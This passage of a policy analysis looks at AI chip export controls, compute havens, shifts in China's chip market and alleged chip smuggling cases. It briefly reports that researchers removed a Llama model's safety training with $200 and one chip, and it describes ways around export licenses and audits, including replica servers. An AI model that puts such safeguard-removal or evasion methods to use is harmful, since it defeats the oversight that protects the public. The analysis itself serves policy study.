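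Companies have an interest in exaggerating the risk of flight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is skeptical of such claims, citing OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Research on pollution supports that skepticism for rules that only add a cost. Chip export controls, however, deny some buyers the product altogether, so those buyers cannot comply and carry on as before. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that severe restrictions on access to AI, without a supervised alternative, will push demand toward providers outside Western rules. This is a forecast, but it fits the inequality, since B is largest for buyers with no legal option at home.

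### When market access carries a rule abroad

A company that moves its factory or office out of a country must still follow that country's rules on sales if it wants to sell there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's habit of setting standards that companies then follow worldwide. Bradford argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator willing to set strict rules, and customers who can't easily go elsewhere. It also has to be cheaper for the company to make one product for everybody than a separate one for the strict market.

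The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or the training took place. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the law, notes that some observers see the act's territorial provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating themselves or their systems.

Bradford's last condition often fails for software. In 2024 Meta withheld a new multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment, and released it elsewhere. The EU rules therefore affected Europeans' access to the model more than its design. A developer with no European customers, such as a military laboratory or a criminal group, has even less reason to comply.

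US chip controls work similarly from the supply side, since Washington controls access to a product that foreign companies need. A data center operator in Norway follows American rules on whom it may serve because it will want more Nvidia chips in a few years. This power lasts only while there is no good substitute. Rhodium Group infers in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

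Governments could also agree on common rules, which would leave companies fewer places to relocate. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off in which countries that regulate separately invite arbitrage or fragment the market, while differing national interests make harmonization difficult. Clubs of countries with similar interests are a possible compromise. A club of chip-producing countries is more promising than most because it would need very few members.

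### Satellites without American parts

The closest precedent for the chip controls is US export controls on commercial satellites. In the mid-1990s, American satellite companies helped China investigate failed launches of its Long March rockets, and many in Congress believed that this advice had also helped China's missile program. Congress moved communications satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, which covers military goods, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed a State Department license under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and sales to China became practically impossible. A European satellite with a single listed American part came under the same rules.

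Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites that it sold as "ITAR-free". One of them, ChinaSat 6B, was launched on a Long March rocket in 2007. Buyers with no connection to China also had reason to be interested, since American licenses took time and were not certain to be granted.

American manufacturers lost substantial market share in these years. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that their share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent. According to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, their share of revenue fell from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent in the mid-2000s.

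How much of this decline the controls caused is disputed. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, US space companies estimated that export controls had cost them about $1 billion to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, but they also wanted looser rules. Customers worldwide ordered only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts could noticeably change market shares. The late 1990s were also an unusual starting point, because American companies were then building the Iridium and Globalstar networks, with dozens of satellites each. The telecommunications market then crashed, and European manufacturers, which had been improving for years, competed for fewer orders. The controls probably explain part of the decline, but market shares alone can't show how much.

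The "ITAR-free" satellites are better evidence of regulatory flight, because Thales Alenia designed them to avoid the rule and advertised them that way. But they did not avoid it completely. In 2013 the American components maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unauthorized exports, which included parts for these satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the less restrictive Commerce Department rules in 2014, but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

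Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers in 1999 and had to replace only some components. Making AI chips without any American technology is far harder. But the incentive is similar, and it affects buyers the controls never targeted. A cloud company in Brazil may prefer a slower chip from another country if it fears that the US government will one day restrict the American one.

### Would anyone supply a compute haven?

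A country might try to attract AI developers with lax regulation, much as tax havens attract money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that such a "compute haven" is unlikely because it would need a large number of advanced chips, whereas a tax haven needs little more than laws and banks. The companies that dominate the production of these chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these countries regulate the most powerful AI systems at home, they will have no reason to supply a rival that could undercut their rules or endanger them. The haven could not rely on a stockpile for long either, since chips become outdated within a few years at most.

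Belfield builds on this to propose a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that meet agreed safety standards could import large quantities of the best chips. Large importers without these standards, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would then have a strong reason to adopt them.

The argument depends on the producing countries agreeing with one another and putting safety ahead of sales. US policy since 2024 gives some reason to doubt that they will. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after protests and later created a way to sell H200 chips to China itself. A country that buys many chips and is a useful ally might keep weak rules for a long time without penalty.

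Belfield concedes that restricting supply creates incentives for smuggling, for algorithms that need less compute, and for domestic chip industries. In 2024 Belfield judged diversion to be relatively small and an independent Chinese supply chain to be years if not decades away. The estimate of diversion now looks too low. *5G CATS* describes an indictment from October 2026 alleging that more than $300 million in servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. It also mentions an estimate that about $1 billion in Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

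These are large sums, but a haven for the most advanced AI would need much more. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. That is enough to train a powerful model, and about 33 times as many as a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license. But Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, and nobody could smuggle that many chips or hide a facility that large.

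Better algorithms also weaken the argument. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed for any given level of ability falls every year, while the compute needed to stay at the frontier has kept rising. A haven with a few thousand smuggled chips could therefore reach today's level of ability some years from now, though it would still lag behind the leaders. That may be enough for some customers, such as someone who wants help with a particular cyberattack and doesn't need the best model available.

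Domestic chip production is the most serious long-run problem for Belfield's argument. Once a country outside the group can make competitive chips in large numbers, it can supply havens itself, and the group's refusal to do so no longer matters. When that might happen depends more on manufacturing yields and memory supply in China than on anything in the theory.

An article in Lawfare, by contrast, predicts that effective AI regulation will lead to offshoring, much as taxes lead wealthy people to spread their assets over several countries. In its example, a company that wants to influence a foreign election uses a holding company in Bermuda to run a model licensed from a firm in Ireland. This is quite plausible, and it doesn't contradict Belfield, because running an existing model takes far less compute than training a leading one. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety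 training from one of Meta's Llama models with $200 and a single chip. Chip-producing countries can't prevent havens for such activity by withholding exports.

Belfield describes a state that plans to become a haven, which other governments would notice. But a country with few customs inspectors and no export control law might become one by accident, perhaps without its government knowing that the chips are there. The argument is therefore convincing for open havens that train the largest models, and much less so for small or hidden ones.

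### What can move under each control

Smugglers can evade destination licenses quickly and at little cost, since registering a buyer in an unlisted country takes only a few weeks. A legitimate data center can also move to an unlisted country, but it needs land, power and construction, so the move costs far more and may take years. The exporting government decides whether to grant the license, and Nvidia and the server builders control the first sale, but nobody has much control over the small resellers further down the chain.

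**Headquarters-based licenses** depend on who owns the buyer, so avoiding them requires changing the ownership or appearing to. A Chinese company can give up part of a venture to local partners, who may then take the profits or the chips, or pay someone to pose as the owner. Exporters and governments can stop this only if they can find out who really owns the buyer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their true owners from January 2024 would make shell companies less useful, but the Treasury Department exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

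**Remote-access licenses** restrict the renting of chips. To avoid them, a customer only has to move data and software, which is cheap and quick. The US version applies in every foreign country, so the customer must find a provider that breaks the rule, use chips outside US jurisdiction, or divide the work so that each part stays below the limit. Ansari compares the last method to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and cites research showing that large training runs can now be spread out using a hundredth of the network bandwidth they once needed. However, data center operators depend on future chip deliveries, so they have a reason to comply. Egan and Heim also point out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported one.

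**Know-your-customer (KYC) duties for cloud providers** are the easiest to escape if only one country imposes them. The customer opens an account with a provider somewhere else, usually without breaking any law. Most customers have no reason to do this, because an identity check is little trouble. Egan and Heim warn, however, that a scheme run by the United States alone could push customers who highly value privacy toward less regulated countries. Some of them will be the customers the checks are meant to identify. Customers who need thousands of linked chips depend on the big American cloud companies, but those who need only 50 can go elsewhere.

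The history of similar rules for banks suggests that penalties matter as much as the duty to report. US banks had been under a reporting requirement since the early 1970s, but they largely ignored it until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim report that filings then rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers. An international body now publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards against money laundering, and its members apply extra checks to business from those countries, but no similar arrangement exists for compute.

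**Domestic reporting or licensing of large training runs** can apply to the place where the chips are or to the company that trains the model. If the rule depends on where the chips are, a company with data centers in several countries can avoid it by training in another one at little extra cost. If it applies to the company, avoiding it means moving the headquarters and probably many of the researchers, who may refuse to go. A reporting duty is hardly worth that effort, because reporting is a small burden next to the cost of the run, which Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 at no less than $100 million in rented compute for a run large enough to meet the US reporting threshold. Developers have more reason to avoid a license that the government might refuse, because they could lose the whole project. The governments that host the few leading developers have the most control. Their control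 would shrink if developers could train leading models on many small, scattered sites, and Ansari cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing.

Equipment and foundry controls are the hardest to escape by moving, because companies in a few allied countries control the bottleneck. A chip designer that can't use TSMC has to accept a worse foundry, since building an equivalent would take many years. These controls also create the strongest incentive to build a separate supply chain, and a country that has spent a decade and hundreds of billions of dollars on one is unlikely to abandon it when the rules change.

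**On-chip mechanisms** build the rule into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including caps on computation and chips that need a license to keep working. The rule still applies when such a chip is moved to another country. To escape it, the owner would have to tamper with the chip, which may be difficult, or use older chips without the mechanism. The designer and whoever holds the digital keys control the bottleneck. The satellite precedent suggests that honest customers may also turn to foreign chips if they think Washington could switch theirs off.

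Rules tied to the place of sale, such as the EU AI Act, let companies train models anywhere. A company can avoid them only by giving up its customers in that market. For a large developer with many European users, this would usually cost more than complying, while a small one might leave. The regulator has little influence over models that nobody sells in its market.

### A predicted order of vulnerability

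The inequality and the precedents suggest the following ranking of controls for the next few years, from most to least likely to lose their effect because activity moves abroad. The ranking is a judgment, and the middle positions are close.

| Position | Control | Evidence that would upset the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud KYC duties in one country | Customers who fail the checks give up instead of finding another provider |
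| 2 | Destination licenses | Smuggling routes stay the same after a country joins the list |
| 3 | Remote-access licenses | Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers falls sharply and does not reappear at smaller sites |
| 4 | Headquarters-based licenses | Exporters often miss Chinese owners even where the owners make no effort to hide |
| 5 | Domestic rules on large training runs | Leading developers move training abroad soon after a government imposes a license |
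| 6 | On-chip mechanisms | Owners disable them cheaply, or many buyers choose chips without them |
| 7 | Rules tied to the place of sale | Large developers leave the EU market instead of complying |
| 8 | Equipment and foundry controls | Chinese factories produce competitive AI chips in large numbers within a few years |

The last row affects most of the others. Licenses based on destination, headquarters or remote access all depend on buyers needing chips that fall under US law. So do on-chip mechanisms, if only American designers install them. If China could export competitive chips in large numbers, a customer could avoid all of these controls by switching suppliers, without a front company or a hidden owner. Rules tied to the place of sale would still apply, whoever made the chips.

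## Industry data: how chip production and sales have shifted

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, as saying that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. By mid-2026 it had about a third. Chinese companies have taken most of the rest, but it is less clear whether they have built a supply chain outside US control. Some of their chips contain foreign silicon and memory, and sales figures count weak and powerful chips equally.

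### Market shares in China

The most detailed figures come from the market research company IDC, whose reports Reuters has seen. Pan and Chen (2026) reported the totals for 2025, Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives the breakdown, and Tom's Hardware adds Huawei's share. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) covers the first half of 2026.

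| AI chips shipped in China | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| All Chinese makers | 1.65 million (41%) | at least 47% |
| of which Huawei | about 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| AMD | 160,000 (4%) | no figure |
| Total | about 4 million | about 2 million |

The 2026 total is Nvidia's 678,000 chips divided by its 34 percent share. The 47 percent combines the shares of Huawei and four smaller companies: Alibaba's T-Head (7 percent), Cambricon (5), Kunlunxin (4) and Hygon (3). IDC tracks six more Chinese suppliers, so the true Chinese share is higher. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

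Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. Huawei's growth may have slowed. If it shipped 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, it shipped about 512,000 in the second half, and the latest figure is only 12 percent higher. The whole market has stopped growing in units, since 2 million chips in six months matches the average pace of 2025, but Chinese makers' share of it has risen.

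According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report, IDC did not specify which chips make up Nvidia's 34 percent share or reveal whether it had counted advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Very few can have been H200s, because Nvidia had delivered almost none by July. Some were probably weaker cards that need no license, and others may have entered China without a required license.

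Forecasts for domestic chips are much higher than these figures. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, cites a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60 percent of the market by the end of 2026, more than twice its share in the first half. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of 90 percent for Chinese makers as a group.

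### The failed return of the H200

Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its total, according to its annual report. The US decision to license H200 sales in January 2026 gave the company a chance to win back some of the business it had since lost. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from Taiwan. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

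Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). More companies had licenses by July, but Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

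By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which requires its own import approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips were getting through. But most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China, about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that these shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company's forecast for the next quarter excludes Chinese data center revenue.

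AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. The Reuters figure may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales.

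US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US rules these chips have already reached China. If their owners use them in Hong Kong because they can't bring them to Shenzhen, a Chinese rule will have moved the computing. Sending the chips on to Malaysia would be a reexport and would need another US license.

Relaxing the US control did not restore Nvidia's old market. This also fits the OECD's finding that manufacturers facing high energy prices moved assets abroad but did not bring them back when prices fell. Nvidia's customers, however, seem to have wanted its chips, since several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s once Beijing allowed it.

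### How much computing power Chinese chips provide

Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the H100's performance when running language models, according to Hart. It is much further behind newer chips. Nvidia's B300 performs about seven times as many 4-bit operations per second, although this comparison favors Nvidia, which designed its latest chips for that format.

TPP gives a fairer comparison. Huawei engineers have published a speed for the 910C of about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 12,000, one third of the B200's 36,000. If all 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were 910Cs, then:

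572,000 × 12,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 190,000 B200s

At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, these chips would cost about $7.6 billion. Nvidia now takes in that much from data centers in less than a week. The comparison is rough, because Huawei sells several models and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Comparisons with Nvidia's China-only products can mislead. Tom's Hardware mentions a claim that Huawei's Atlas 350, launched in March 2026, has nearly three times the performance of the H20. But Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US rules, and its total processing performance (TPP) is only about 2,400. If the claim refers to computing speed, the Atlas 350 still has less than half the TPP of an H100.

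Chinese customers who switch from Nvidia also have to adapt their software, because programs written for Nvidia's graphics processors need changes to run well on other types of accelerators. IDC counted 1.016 million of these other accelerators in the first half of 2026, slightly more than half the market, and most came from Chinese manufacturers (Radar Digital, *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Converting the software slows the switch, but a company that has paid for the conversion has less reason to return to Nvidia.

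### Chinese designs from foreign factories

A Chinese-branded chip may be made outside China. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found silicon from TSMC, which is not allowed to make such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered matching silicon. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so this was enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging.

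These dies may explain why two figures for Huawei's 2025 AI chips differ so much. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but IDC later counted shipments of about 812,000. Either the official estimate was far too low, or Huawei was also using TSMC dies from its stockpile, or IDC counted older and simpler products that Kessler had left out. If the stockpile explains much of the difference, a good part of the chips counted toward Chinese firms' market share in 2025 contained dies made in Taiwan.

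The November 2026 provisions on foundries and packaging contractors should reduce future orders of this kind, but they cannot recover dies that Huawei already has.

### Lithography, yield and memory

Chinese factories face three constraints that more money can't quickly remove. One is lithography. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the license lapse under US pressure before the machine shipped, Reuters reported in January 2020. SMIC, China's leading foundry, therefore uses older machines that print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of error.

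Those errors reduce yield, the share of chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield for the 910C had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. That increase roughly doubles a factory's output of working chips without new machines, so improving yields could raise Chinese production quickly even if the equipment controls hold.

The equipment controls have also left room for large purchases. The industry association SEMI put Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment at almost $50 billion in 2024, more than 40 percent of the world total. Much of this went into factories for older types of chips, but some of the machines can also be used to make advanced ones, and buyers had good reason to stock up before the next round of controls.

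High-bandwidth memory may be the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and the Chinese company CXMT was only starting to produce it. In September 2025 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated that foreign suppliers, mainly Samsung, had provided China with about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 chips.

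Huawei shipped nearly 1.4 million AI chips from January 2025 to June 2026, by IDC's count. If all had been 910Cs, they would have used about 11 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of the estimated stockpile. Many were probably simpler models that need half as much memory, and Huawei has also announced memory of its own. Still, Chinese output in 2027 will probably depend heavily on how fast local manufacturers learn to make this memory. The new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold by itself, as Morrison Foerster points out, so limits on those sales depend on the separate restrictions from 2024.

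### What happens to suppliers when a customer is listed

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how companies respond to a control, which market shares alone can't show. It covers all 732 Chinese companies and institutions added to three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American companies that had been selling to them.

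The method treats each round of listings as a separate experiment. It compares suppliers that had a customer on the list with suppliers that also exported to China but had no listed customer. Both groups come from the same industry and size class, and the comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after. In simplified form:

outcome = effect of the listing + the company's usual level + the trend among similar companies + error

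This removes influences that affected a whole industry at once, such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. The two groups also showed similar trends before the listings, which makes it more plausible that the listings caused the later differences.

American suppliers stopped selling to listed companies, as Washington intended. But they also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed companies or end up on a list themselves. The percentages are based on small numbers, since an affected supplier ended only about one such relationship every two years.

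The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent compared with similar companies, and banks tightened their lending. Their investment did not fall significantly.

Suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain in the 20 trading days after a listing. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which across 156 suppliers gives the study's total of about $130 billion. Some of the loss was probably temporary. In a newer study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli follow the same kind of shock through US mutual funds. Funds with more money in affected suppliers did worse and sold some of those shares, but the prices later recovered.

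Chinese buyers replaced their lost suppliers much more successfully. The listed companies had about as many suppliers as before, but fewer were American and more were Chinese. Crosignani and colleagues examined 6,372 suppliers of Chinese companies, including 600 suppliers with a listed customer, to see whether the listed companies also bought more from third countries. Revenue rose after the listing at non-American suppliers with a listed customer, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. ASML, for example, kept selling advanced machines to China for years before the Dutch government restricted them.

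This evidence has two weaknesses when applied to AI chips. Most of the listings came before October 2022 and affected many kinds of electronics and machinery. The study also counts suppliers without measuring what they provide. A company that replaces an American maker of connectors with a Chinese one loses little, but one that replaces Nvidia may get a third of the computing power per chip. The results show that Chinese companies look for substitutes quickly, but not whether those substitutes are as good.

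Crosignani and colleagues cite a similar finding by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) that US export controls encouraged Chinese companies to develop technology that relies less on American inputs.

Whether the United States gains overall from export controls depends on what it values. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, models trade in technology between rivals and finds no reason for export controls if governments care only about consumption. In that model, the case for controls must therefore rest on national security, which may justify losing some sales.

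### Products without American parts

Foreign companies that gain business from a US control usually do so by selling more of an existing product. Some go further and redesign a product to remove American content, as Thales Alenia did with its satellites. Huawei is the best-documented case among Chinese technology companies. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese substitutes and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Huawei did this more to replace parts it could no longer buy than to escape US jurisdiction.

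A foreign maker of chip equipment has a different motive for avoiding American parts. It can still buy them, but using too many may bring its machine under US law, and it could then lose Chinese customers. Removing American parts helps less since BIS's equipment rule of December 2024. Under that rule, a machine can fall under US controls if it contains even one chip made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine contains chips. The rule exempts equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia.

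The incentive to remove American parts is therefore strongest for Japanese and Dutch companies, whose own governments restrict some of the same sales. Public examples are scarce, and a company that depends on American customers has little reason to advertise that it designs around American law. No large equipment maker appears to openly sell a "US-free" product line, so chipmaking has no clear equivalent to the satellite precedent yet.

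### Did the controls cause the shift?

China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan set ambitious targets for domestic production. Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Some of the growth in Chinese chips would therefore have happened under any US policy.

The US had imposed chip controls before the October 2022 rule. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and later added SMIC, with a presumption of denial for equipment that only the most advanced chips require. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds that political rivalry reduced the flow of technology between countries more strongly after 2017. A comparison of the years before and after 2022 will miss the effect of these earlier measures.

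Beijing has also reduced demand for Nvidia's products. Pan and Chen describe a campaign to move government agencies and companies to domestic chips, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips. Beijing was mostly responsible for the low volume of H200 sales, since Washington was willing to allow them and Chinese companies were willing to buy.

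Beijing's caution is partly a response to the controls, since a government that has seen a foreign supplier's products become unavailable several times has good reason not to depend on them. That makes its caution weaker evidence than supporters of the controls might think that Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out anyway. The controls may have led buyers to switch away from Nvidia in 2026 even where they no longer blocked the sale.

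The main evidence that controls sped up substitution is how quickly the market changed. Nvidia's share fell from the 95 percent Huang cited to 55 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in early 2026, though Huang had an obvious interest in blaming the controls. Hart reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, rose nearly 2,000 percent in a year, from less than $10 million to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026.

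The new chips may have provided more computing power than the Nvidia chips they replaced. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. If the missing Nvidia chips were H20s and the additional Huawei chips were 910Cs, the Huawei chips had more than twice the total TPP of the missing Nvidia chips. The H20's fast memory makes it better at running trained models than its TPP suggests, so the real gain was smaller.

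**The case that controls slowed China's total compute** rests on comparing the present with what Chinese companies could have bought without them. If China still accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue of $107.6 billion a quarter, and could buy any chip, it would spend $14 billion a quarter, enough for 350,000 B200s at $40,000 each. Over six months, that would be 700,000 B200s, with nearly four times the computing power of everything Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. The estimate may be too low, because controls had already reduced China's share when it was 13 percent.

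China's overall position is consistent with a slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a fraction of existing systems, and China's low share could also be due to American companies spending far more on data centers. Li reports that Nvidia's chips remain dominant for training leading models in China, which suggests that developers still want them where performance matters most.

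Evidence from customers is more limited. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Eighty percent had exceeded their infrastructure budgets, mostly because AI projects cost so much. Scarce chips would cause this overspending, but so would enthusiasm for AI. The survey concluded that the move to local chips was making progress.

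The two cases are compatible, because substitution concerns who supplies the chips and the slowdown concerns how much computing power China has. The evidence for a slowdown is stronger so far, because Chinese output is small compared with what Nvidia could have supplied, and part of it relied on foreign dies and memory. That could change if yields keep improving and CXMT solves its memory problems. In that case, Chinese factories would likely keep the customers they have gained, whatever exports the US allows.

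### China's own export controls

Production that leaves US jurisdiction may come under Chinese jurisdiction instead. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would also be exempt. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

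ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A Chinese developer could then need the Chinese government's permission to run a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, while the data center needs a US license to serve the developer. If a foreign cloud company chose Chinese computing clusters to avoid American controls, its new supplier might also need an export license.

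## Court files and investigations: how chips pass through third countries

Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have described several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Sales figures can't show these routes, but most of what the prosecutors describe is still allegation. A US case may begin with a criminal complaint, in which an investigator describes, under oath, enough evidence to justify an arrest. An indictment means that a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution, found enough evidence for a trial. Only a guilty plea or verdict establishes guilt, and a plea does so only for the person who enters it.

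EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. Some have pleaded guilty. In one case, the court excluded key evidence, so prosecutors may not be able to prove everything they first allege.

### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. By their account, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United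 States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. Company-1 then allegedly had them repackaged and sent to buyers in China.

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that total as the size of the smuggling case, but prosecutors specify an amount for diversion only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million in servers allegedly went to China. At an assumed $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 1,275 servers and 10,200 chips. If the chips were all B200s, they had about 30 times the computing power that a foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

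The surge came in the weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement was due to apply on May 15, 2025. This timing suggests that buyers may have rushed to get ahead of the rule, although the Justice Department's announcement does not explain the surge.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

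The defendants also allegedly placed thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes reports that an audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly on display again when a Commerce Department officer inspected in December 2025. Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun preparing them.

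If this account is right, a warehouse visit is weak evidence of where the chips are, because an inspector who only counts machines and reads their labels can't tell a server from a good replica. The inspector could tell them apart by switching them on.

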